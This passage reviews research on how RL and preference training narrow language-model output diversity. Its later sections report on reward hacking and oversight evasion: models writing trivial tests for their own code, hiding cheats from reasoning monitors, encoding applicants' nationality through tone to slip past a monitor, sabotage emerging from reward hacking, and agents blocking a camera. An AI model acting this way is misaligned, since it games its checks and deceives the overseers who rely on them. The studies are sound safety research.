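The model's coverage first grew, then shrank to roughly where it began. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would therefore think that training had caused no loss.

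Some of the early growth probably came from better formatting. Fewer than 3 percent of the base model's answers were in the required format, and the checker could not count correct solutions in any other format. Zhou and Li therefore measure the losses from step 50. Formatting doesn't explain the later fall in coverage, because the model's answers followed the format slightly more often at step 275 than at step 50.

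The paper's text says accuracy (pass@1) rose more than fiftyfold over the same period, from step 50 to step 275, but the table shows a rise from 5.1 to 28.5 percent, which is less than sixfold. A fiftyfold rise would fit a comparison with step 25 rather than step 50.

Part of the fall in coverage came from puzzles that the model stopped solving altogether. But coverage also fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. It could still solve these puzzles, but it had dropped many of their solutions.

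The settings in this run disfavored rare solutions, because the model made only one attempt at a puzzle before each update and there was no KL penalty. However, Zhou and Li found the same pattern in a publicly released series of models that another developer had trained with GRPO. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1 to 42.9 percent and coverage fell from 46.7 to 26.8. Neither run shows whether rewards or penalties caused the loss, though the earlier experiments with penalty-only training suggest that rewards cause most of the narrowing.

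### Deletion or disuse

A solution might disappear because the model can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. To distinguish these, Zhou and Li gave the trained model the first number and operation of a valid solution, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and let it finish. They counted how often it reached the target with a solution that began that way.

The hint raised the success rate at step 275 from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. Some of this improvement came from leaving the model less to work out. Completing the sum at random would have reached the target about 7 percent of the time, a third as often as the model did. At step 50, the same hint had produced a success rate of 11.3 percent, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions.

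The rate of 1.8 percent doesn't by itself show that training made the model neglect these solutions, because the rate at step 50 was only 0.9 percent. A more selective test gives better evidence of disuse. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that the model had used at least 5 percent of the time at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the later model could still complete a valid solution, and did so 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for the earlier model.

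The model's probabilities changed in the same way. Zhou and Li took 1,530 written-out solutions and measured how likely the model was to produce each token at training steps 25 and 275. Tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, compared with only about 1.3 times for tokens after it.

The hint worked less well for solutions that the model had probably never used much. In a separate set of 250 puzzles, the researchers tried 276 openings that the trained model never chose, whether or not it had chosen them earlier. The model completed only 8.7 percent of these attempts. Puzzles with four numbers were also much harder than those with three. On the four-number puzzles, the hint led to success 4.9 percent of the time, against 1.3 percent by chance.

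A model can seem to have lost an ability that it has only stopped using, and a small change to the context can reveal it. The model solved 33 puzzles at step 50 that it did not solve at step 275, even when Zhou and Li gave it 2,048 attempts at each. They then took the model's own failed attempts at 32 of these puzzles, cut each one off at a point where the model could try again, and added a valid opening. The model now reached the target in 22.7 percent of attempts. When they added no opening, it still succeeded in 11.7 percent.

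Zhou and Li also tried to make the model use a wider range of solutions without giving it the opening. They tested each method with 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

| | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Model at step 275** | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| **Asking for a different method** | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| **Sampling more randomly** | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| **Blending in weights from step 50** | 30.5% | 15.2% |
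| **Half the attempts from the step-50 model** | 16.1% | 21.1% |

In one group of layers, blending replaced some of the later model's weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) with roughly the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. This raised coverage by 37 percent without reducing accuracy. Blending is a useful remedy, but it is weaker evidence of disuse than the hint, because it brings back information from the earlier model, while the hint leaves the network unchanged.

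More extreme random sampling recovered more solutions. In a separate test with 320 attempts per puzzle, the best setting raised coverage from 10.8 to 19.4 percent, while the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) fell from 28.4 to 23.8 percent.

These results suggest that training mostly left the neglected solutions in the network. However, the hints that worked came from a program that already had every solution, and asking the model for a different method barely helped. Someone who wants an unexpected method may therefore be unable to get it from the model without already knowing how it begins.

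Imitation preserved far more variety. When Zhou and Li trained a similar model on lists of valid solutions, its coverage reached 70.9 percent and its pass@1 was 33.3 percent. But somebody has to list the solutions in advance, which is impossible for strategies nobody has thought of.

### How often training favours an unlikely choice

Other researchers have looked for new strategies one token at a time. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (March 2026) took answers written by two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and checked how likely the base model was to choose each token. One version was trained with DAPO, which allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. The other, SimpleRL, was trained more conservatively.

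The base and trained models gave almost the same probabilities at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. Where they differed substantially, the trained model's most probable token was usually among the base model's top three. The base model gave that token a probability below 1 percent in only about 5 percent of these cases under DAPO and in almost none under SimpleRL.

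A few of these choices were enough to change accuracy. The researchers had the base model answer problems from the AIME 2024 competition, but replaced its tokens with the SimpleRL model's where the two models differed most. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8 percent to about 25 percent, which matched the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

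Meng and colleagues conclude that training mainly selects among choices that were already plausible under the base model. This is convincing for single tokens, but a strategy consists of many choices. If a method depends on ten choices that each have a 20 percent chance in the base model, the base model will make all ten only about once in ten million attempts. A tester almost certainly wouldn't see the method before training, even though no single step would look unusual. DAPO answers can also differ from the base model's most likely choices in hundreds of places, so even if only 5 percent of those differences are very unlikely choices, one answer could contain several of them.

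Yue and colleagues' evidence from whole answers has a similar weakness. They found that the base model gave the trained model's answers fairly high probabilities, but they examined only two problems and averaged over all the tokens in an answer. A few decisive, improbable choices could have little effect on that average.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a similar substitution to test whether a model can gain accuracy without losing variety. Their trained version of Qwen3-4B solved 19.3 percent of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, and the base model solved 10 percent. They then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent, which is about 90 percent of the gain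 from training.

The trained model began nearly all its answers with "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word alone raised its pass@1 to 13.2 percent. This part of the gain looks more like bringing out an existing behaviour than learning new mathematics. But most of the improvement came from later token choices, where the base model's most likely tokens worked much less well.

With 256 attempts, the combined system also solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5 percent compared with 61.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues had kept most of the changes that improved accuracy and restored the base model's randomness everywhere else. Much of the narrowing therefore seems unnecessary for the gain in accuracy, at least in this model. However, the combined system takes a lot of computation because it runs both models for every token.

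### Larger models and longer problems

Countdown solutions are very short, so once a model has chosen the first operation, it has little left to do. To see whether the same thing happens in longer problems, Zhou and Li tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems. Training left pass@64 almost unchanged in both, but the entropy of the first calculations fell by 30 percent in the smaller model and 41 percent in the larger one.

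In one problem, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he intended, drops 5 and has 110 left. One way to find last year's total is to work backwards: 110 + 5 − 15 = 100, and half of that is 50. Another is to call last year's total x and solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After training, it used the equation in 53 of 64 attempts and never worked backwards.

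Zhou and Li then had the trained models continue from first calculations that only the base models had used. The trained models reached the right answer 85 percent of the time on school mathematics problems and 71 percent on harder ones. They could therefore usually solve a problem from a start they had abandoned, though they may sometimes have done so by switching back to a familiar method. Zhou and Li had no complete list of solutions to check this against.

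Training does not always narrow the range of strategies a model uses. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, went through imitation and preference training before verifiable-reward training. Its pass@1 rose from 44.7 percent after imitation training to 61.3 percent after verifiable-reward training, while the variety of its first calculations fell only slightly. The final model still worked backwards in 6 of its 64 answers to the cookie problem, all of which were correct. The models differed in many other ways, so the order of the training stages may not be why OLMo-3's variety fell so little.

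The largest models that these researchers compared before and after training had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. Developers of leading commercial models train with much more computing power and on more varied tasks, and they rarely release the versions that preceded reinforcement learning. Longer training could suppress more solutions, or it could lead to discoveries like those in the Manufactoria puzzles.

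d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but only in their finished form. The models answered nearly every question correctly and kept giving the same solutions. On one set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Much weaker Qwen models gave more varied correct answers. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because the leading models also differ in size, data and every other stage of training.

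Different models tended to converge on different solutions. Combining the answers of two models gave more valid solutions than either model gave alone. A method that one model has stopped using may therefore still be common in another.

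## Experiments with training on human preferences

A program can check a Countdown solution, so a strange but correct solution gets the same reward as an ordinary one. Developers use preference training for tasks where a program can't judge the result, such as writing a good poem or a useful summary. The people who compare the answers, and the reward model trained on their comparisons, may rate an answer lower simply because it is unfamiliar.

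Even a mild preference for familiar answers can make unusual ones much rarer after training. Suppose raters compare a conventional summary with an equally useful unusual one and choose the conventional one 60 percent of the time. A standard reward model sets the gap between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds, here log(60/40), or 0.405. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the original model's ratio of conventional to unusual summaries by exp(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. A real training run may stop well short of that, but it moves the ratio in the same direction.

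### Better summaries, less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons.

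GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated the preference-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts higher than the other model's. It did the same for summaries of news articles, which neither model had trained on. In a separate test on following instructions, preference training helped most when the instructions differed most from those in training.

To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Preference training greatly reduced the number of distinct word sequences. It also brought the summaries closer in meaning, as measured by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. But a third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear loss of variety in the instruction-following models, though they suspect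 that their measures work poorly on long answers.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The reward model's scoring can't fully explain this, because selecting high-scoring summaries without changing the policy didn't have the same effect. When the imitation-trained model wrote 16 summaries of each post and only the highest-scoring one was kept, the summaries varied from post to post at least as much as they did without selection, on the first two measures.

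A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, much as a weak one reduced pass@128 in the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues.

A reader needs only one good summary, so losing alternative wordings may do no harm. The study doesn't show whether any of the lost summaries were better than those that remained.

### Raters' taste for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and believe text more when it is familiar and easy to process. If raters' comparisons reflect this tendency, even a perfect reward model will learn it.

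The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability per token that a large base model gave it. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

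In four other datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so the tendency is not limited to human raters. But the pairs were not matched for correctness, and better answers may be more typical. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and raters are right to prefer the clearer one. The evidence that raters favour typical text is therefore stronger than the evidence that this preference is a mistake.

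Zhang and colleagues represent the taste as an extra term in the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real merit, π_ref(y) is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the taste. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the taste, α is 0, and equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the base model. With the taste, training raises that ratio to a power greater than 1. The table shows the effect on two equally good answers, one of which starts out ten times as common as the other.

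| α/β | Power | Ratio under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | 32 to 1 |
| **1** | 2 | 100 to 1 |
| **2** | 3 | 1,000 to 1 |

The power applies to each complete answer, so a method does even worse if its answers vary a lot in wording. If the ordinary method has one standard wording and the unusual method has ten equally likely ones, a power of 2 turns a 10:1 ratio in favor of the ordinary method into 1,000:1.

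The taste for familiar answers also makes it harder for a better but rarer answer to become common. Without that taste, an answer that starts out ten times rarer than another needs an advantage in merit of only 0.023 to become equally common when β is 0.01. The taste raises the required advantage to (α + β) · log 10, which is 0.25 if α is 0.1. Loosening the KL penalty by reducing β cannot bring this below 0.23, so it no longer lets a slightly better unconventional answer overtake a familiar one.

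Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These figures can't go into the formula because they describe the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The data support the direction of the effect but don't show how large the power is in real training.

The researchers also measured variety at successive stages of training in the Tulu 3 models, which have 70 billion parameters. They asked for continuations of poems and scored variety as 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings:

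| Stage | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| **Base model** | 45.4% |
| **After imitation training** | 20.8% |
| **After preference training** | 10.8% |

About 70 percent of the total fall in variety came during imitation training, and preference training then halved what was left. Raters' choices between answers can't explain the earlier fall. Some of the base model's variety may also have been incoherence that wasn't worth keeping.

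Training a model to imitate examples doesn't always reduce its variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that its models were sometimes more varied than the examples they imitated and sometimes less, and that fine-tuning could bring their variety closer to the target in both cases. The fall in variety in the Tulu models may therefore be due in good part to the examples their developers chose.

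### The model that always wrote about weddings

An accident at OpenAI shows how far a flawed reward model can narrow a language model's output. Dharna and colleagues retell how Paul Christiano's team trained a GPT model too hard to maximize its score from a reward model that rated how positive a text was. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

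According to Christiano, the reward model was a weak judge of sentiment and was probably much more confident that weddings were positive than that other happy events were, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Other happy endings only had to score slightly lower for enough training to remove them, so no rater needed to reject them.

In this case, training removed the conventional endings along with any unconventional ones, leaving little except a reward hack. This is an anecdote without measurements, and the team tested only prompts from fiction, but it shows why a strange result is not evidence that training has preserved a range of strategies.

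### Similar answers from different models

When one model drops a solution to a puzzle, another may still use it, but this may be less likely with open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 questions taken from real conversations, none with a single right answer. They compared the answers by embedding similarity, on which identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

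Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it looks beside the figure for answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-question pairs with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

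Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. The comparison goes back to Heraclitus, so people might often mention a river too, and whether the models' answers are narrow depends on how often people do. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use those answers as a baseline.

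Neither study compares the models with their own base models. The similarity could come from shared training text, imitation of other models' answers or preference training, and these experiments can't separate the three.

### Recovering variety by asking for it

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no further training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a model trained towards typical answers gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but that a typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes must contain several.

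Verbalized sampling kept the variety of the Tulu model's poems at around 30 percent after preference training. That is 66.8 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8 percent for ordinary prompting. When asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", a model given an ordinary prompt repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's home. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

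People who compared pairs of texts also noticed the difference. The table gives their average ratings of variety on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poems** | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| **Stories** | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| **Jokes** | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 93 percent coverage within 100 answers when asked to generate them all, compared with 78 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent.

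Rewording the request can also make the most common idea less dominant without adding many new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which examined book reviews and computer programs, found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety.

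These results only partly match the Countdown experiments. Many neglected solutions were still in the network there too, but asking for a different method brought out very few of them. Jokes and poems may be easier to bring out because a model can list many acceptable ones without working out whether each is correct.

### Whether the lost options were useful

Most of these studies measure differences in wording or ideas, so they would count losing a brilliant metaphor the same as losing a muddled one. A few experiments test whether the missing variety had any value.

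In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had language models play a game of hide-and-seek in which predictable play loses. Each round, the model chose a hiding place, and an opposing program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A model that hid at random would win about 86 percent of rounds. The table shows the percentage won by Llama 3.1 base models and by the Tulu models made from them.

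| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| **After imitation training** | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| **After preference training** | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| **After further reinforcement learning** | 22.4 | 33.2 |

Here training clearly weakened a strategy that works, and again both imitation and preference training contributed. But the strategy was unpredictability itself, not an unconventional method of hiding. The opponent could read the model's probabilities, so an ordinary player would find the trained models harder to beat than this opponent did. West and Potts add that the loss may be good for safety, because agents often use such strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

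Their poetry contest bears more directly on creative work. Three 70-billion-parameter models (the base model and two trained versions) wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. The poems were compared separately on originality, pleasantness and which one people preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem for all four topics. Its coffee poem, for example, described caffeine acting on receptors in the brain, while the trained models wrote about rich aromas and the dawn.

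Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a moderate one with pleasantness (0.34), so training on these preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality. The base model's poems were usually unpopular, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, yet one was the favourite on its topic. A model with a poor average can still produce the best single answer, although four topics are too few to show how often this happens.

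Zhang and colleagues found a practical use for variety in training data. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems each, using several kinds of prompt. A third model wrote the solutions, and three small models then trained on them. The small models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was:

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **None** | 32.8% |
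| **Written one at a time** | 30.6% |
| **Written in lists** | 34.3% |
| **Written with verbalized sampling** | 36.1% |
| **Written with verbalized sampling over several turns** | 37.5% |

Problems written one at a time made the small models slightly worse, while more varied problems made them better. The options that ordinary prompting missed were therefore useful. The experiment didn't include a base model for comparison, so it doesn't show that preference training had suppressed those options.

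Narrowing can also be an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that it leads models to produce efficient code more often. Someone who wants a fast sorting program loses little if the model stops writing slow ones. The paper also reports that the same tendency leaves out part of the range of opinion on other subjects.

### Rewarding quality and novelty together

In tests on poems, verbalized sampling raised variety without a noticeable loss of quality, although smaller models did lose some quality with the basic version. Another version, which had the model reason first, gave the most variety and still scored well on quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the poems, and it may share the usual preference for typical text. If so, it scored the unusual poems too low.

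Other researchers try to preserve good, rare answers during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. DivPO selects training examples to keep rare, high-quality answers, another method gives unique answers more weight, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. The reward adjustment by GX-Chen and colleagues, which makes equally good answers equally likely, reportedly improved both quality and variety, so training for better answers does not have to reduce variety.

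All of these methods still need a grader that can recognise a good answer when it is unusual. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of a large set of answers and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The automatic scores matched human ratings less well for answers that people disagreed about, even when overall quality was comparable. Unconventional answers that some readers love and others dislike are likely to be in that group, and a novelty bonus will not help them if a low quality score has already excluded them.

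## Experiments that train against cheating or against plans an overseer cannot judge

Preference training can make unconventional answers rarer without anyone intending it. Developers also deliberately penalise some unconventional strategies because they are cheats, such as writing a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected answers. A penalty like this may lead the model to find another cheat, or to stop using honest methods that look similar.

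### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a small example in which every way of cheating is known. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It is meant to carry the dirt to a bin, one unit at a time. But its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares with no visible dirt, so it can get the same reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

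A robot that learned from the sensor alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei trained a second robot with a penalty of 2 for each covered patch and for still holding dirt at the end. In its final test, this robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei tested both robots on a single layout.

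The penalty did not clearly remove the other trick, holding dirt until time runs out. At the end, each unit of dirt that no longer shows is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, so the sensor's total gain equals deliveries plus cheats. The second robot made 2 deliveries, but the sensor's gain was 3. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been holding the third unit when time ran out.

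It may have been too slow, but the penalty for holding dirt was also weaker than it looks, because the robot discounted future rewards by 5 percent per step. Leaving aside the shaping rewards, a penalty of 2 that was 14 or more steps away counted for less than the immediate gain of 1 from picking up the dirt.

Osei's accounting also guarantees that if the designers limit the robot to K cheats, the true deliveries fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. This guarantee holds because Osei wrote the environment and could list every way to fool the sensor.

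### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers of real systems can't list every cheat in advance, so they usually penalise one when they notice it and continue training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this tends to fail because the next-highest-scoring strategy is likely to be a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover. He called this the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, a robot that loses points for covering dirt with a rug might use a cushion instead.

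The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when to expect this. Suppose a base model uses one cheat in 1 percent of its attempts and a similar cheat in 0.1 percent. It succeeds honestly in 20 percent of attempts on an easy task and in 0.01 percent on a hard one. Honest successes and undetected cheats get a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. The table shows the best policy before and after the grader learns to reject the first cheat.

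| | Honest success | First cheat | Similar cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task, both cheats accepted** | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| **Easy task, first cheat rejected** | 99.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| **Hard task, both cheats accepted** | 0.9% | 89.7% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| **Hard task, first cheat rejected** | 8.7% | Under 0.1% | 87.3% | 3.9% |

Almost all the probability that the first cheat loses goes to honest solutions on the easy task, but most of it goes to the similar cheat on the hard task. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where honest attempts rarely succeed, which is also where a legitimate new method would be most valuable.

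The best objection to the argument is that this calculation treats every answer as separate, and neural networks don't learn that way. The same network produces both cheats, so penalizing one probably makes the other less likely too. If penalizing the rug cheat also makes the robot less likely to use cushions, the strategy most similar to the penalized one may be the least likely to survive. Developers can also repeat the process, which may eventually remove all the cheats the robot is likely to try.

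Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) reports evidence on both sides of this question. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and the effect evidently spread far beyond similar cheats, because the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

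Safety training on ordinary chat questions spread less well. It made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour, presumably because cheating with permission did less to teach it to be untrustworthy. Inoculation penalises no strategy, so it should pose little risk to honest but unusual methods. But a developer who wants to stop the cheating itself needs another method as well.

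### Cheating that goes unmentioned

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty could affect this written reasoning. Language about cheating fell by 61 percent, but the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats at about the same rate.

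A model can also learn to hide a forbidden method without any penalty for being open about it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a loan application to rewrite without the applicant's nationality. The model then had to accept or reject the loan using only its rewrite. A second model monitored the rewrite and penalised any reference to nationality.

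The researchers rigged the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always correct. Comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70 percent of the time. Each correct decision scored 1 point and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one but kept the finances the same, the rewritten application described the small surplus of income in more doubtful terms.

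In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model would have earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect that its earlier safety training had already made it unlikely to mention nationality, so it learned the hidden signal before it ever mentioned nationality openly.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

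Penalties are little use against a cheat that nobody can detect. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which removes the incentive to set up such cheats. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise:

r(s, a) + all expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

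r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect how training adjusts earlier actions. The approval is far-sighted, but the overseer has to give it without seeing what the action led to.

In the loan experiment, this meant the rewriting step no longer received reward for a correct decision that followed it. The model then scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

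A second experiment let the model influence its own grader. It received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for the solution, and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500. Because Gemini could already solve most such problems, they told it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement.

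After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model was cheating heavily. Asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back in order. Its program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

Across ten training runs with each method, the MONA models scored lower on the tests they had written themselves but higher on tests the researchers had kept back. Both kinds of model tried cheating by writing trivial tests during training, and neither lost points for it, because a trivial test is still valid and correct. But under MONA, writing an easy test earned no credit for the easy marks that followed.

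MONA has no such effect on cheats that take only one step. The model could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can usually detect these cheats more easily, if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

### The blocked camera

The third experiment used a simulated world small enough to calculate the best behaviour exactly. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole.

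Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 20. The intended solution earns 0.90 and the cheat 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the cheat. Under MONA, the simulated overseer values each step by what the agent could still earn by going on to push in one box as intended. A step towards the hole that leaves 9 steps to go has a value of 0.91 and a detour towards the camera that leaves 11 has a value of 0.89, so the agent has no reason to take the detour.

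The table shows how agents with small neural networks behaved after training. DeepMind released the results, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tabulated them.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocks the camera and scores twice** | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| **Pushes in one box as intended** | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| **Fails** | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA also removed the cheat from agents that already used it. Farquhar and colleagues started some training runs with a policy that always blocked the camera, and these agents learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as agents trained from scratch.

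The researchers also varied the training horizon, which is how many steps ahead the training took into account. Agents cheated more often with longer horizons. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents performed strongly without cheating at some horizon, but in a real task nobody would know that horizon in advance.

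Heath's work is the closest to a replication so far, and it only partly supports the original result. Heath re-ran the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best actions directly, but took the neural-network figures in the table from DeepMind's files. Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

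That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether the learned overseer blocked the cheat or just taught the agent very little.

### Good strategies that MONA cannot learn

MONA may remove strategies that work, such as the delivery robot's shortcut along the footpath. An overseer who has only the map approves less of turning into the unmarked passage than of continuing along the pavement, and the early arrival doesn't reinforce the turn. The robot stops using the passage, whether it is a footpath or a garden, because the overseer couldn't see in advance why the turn would help.

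Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but also won't learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". A surprising strategy like Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for these agents to find.

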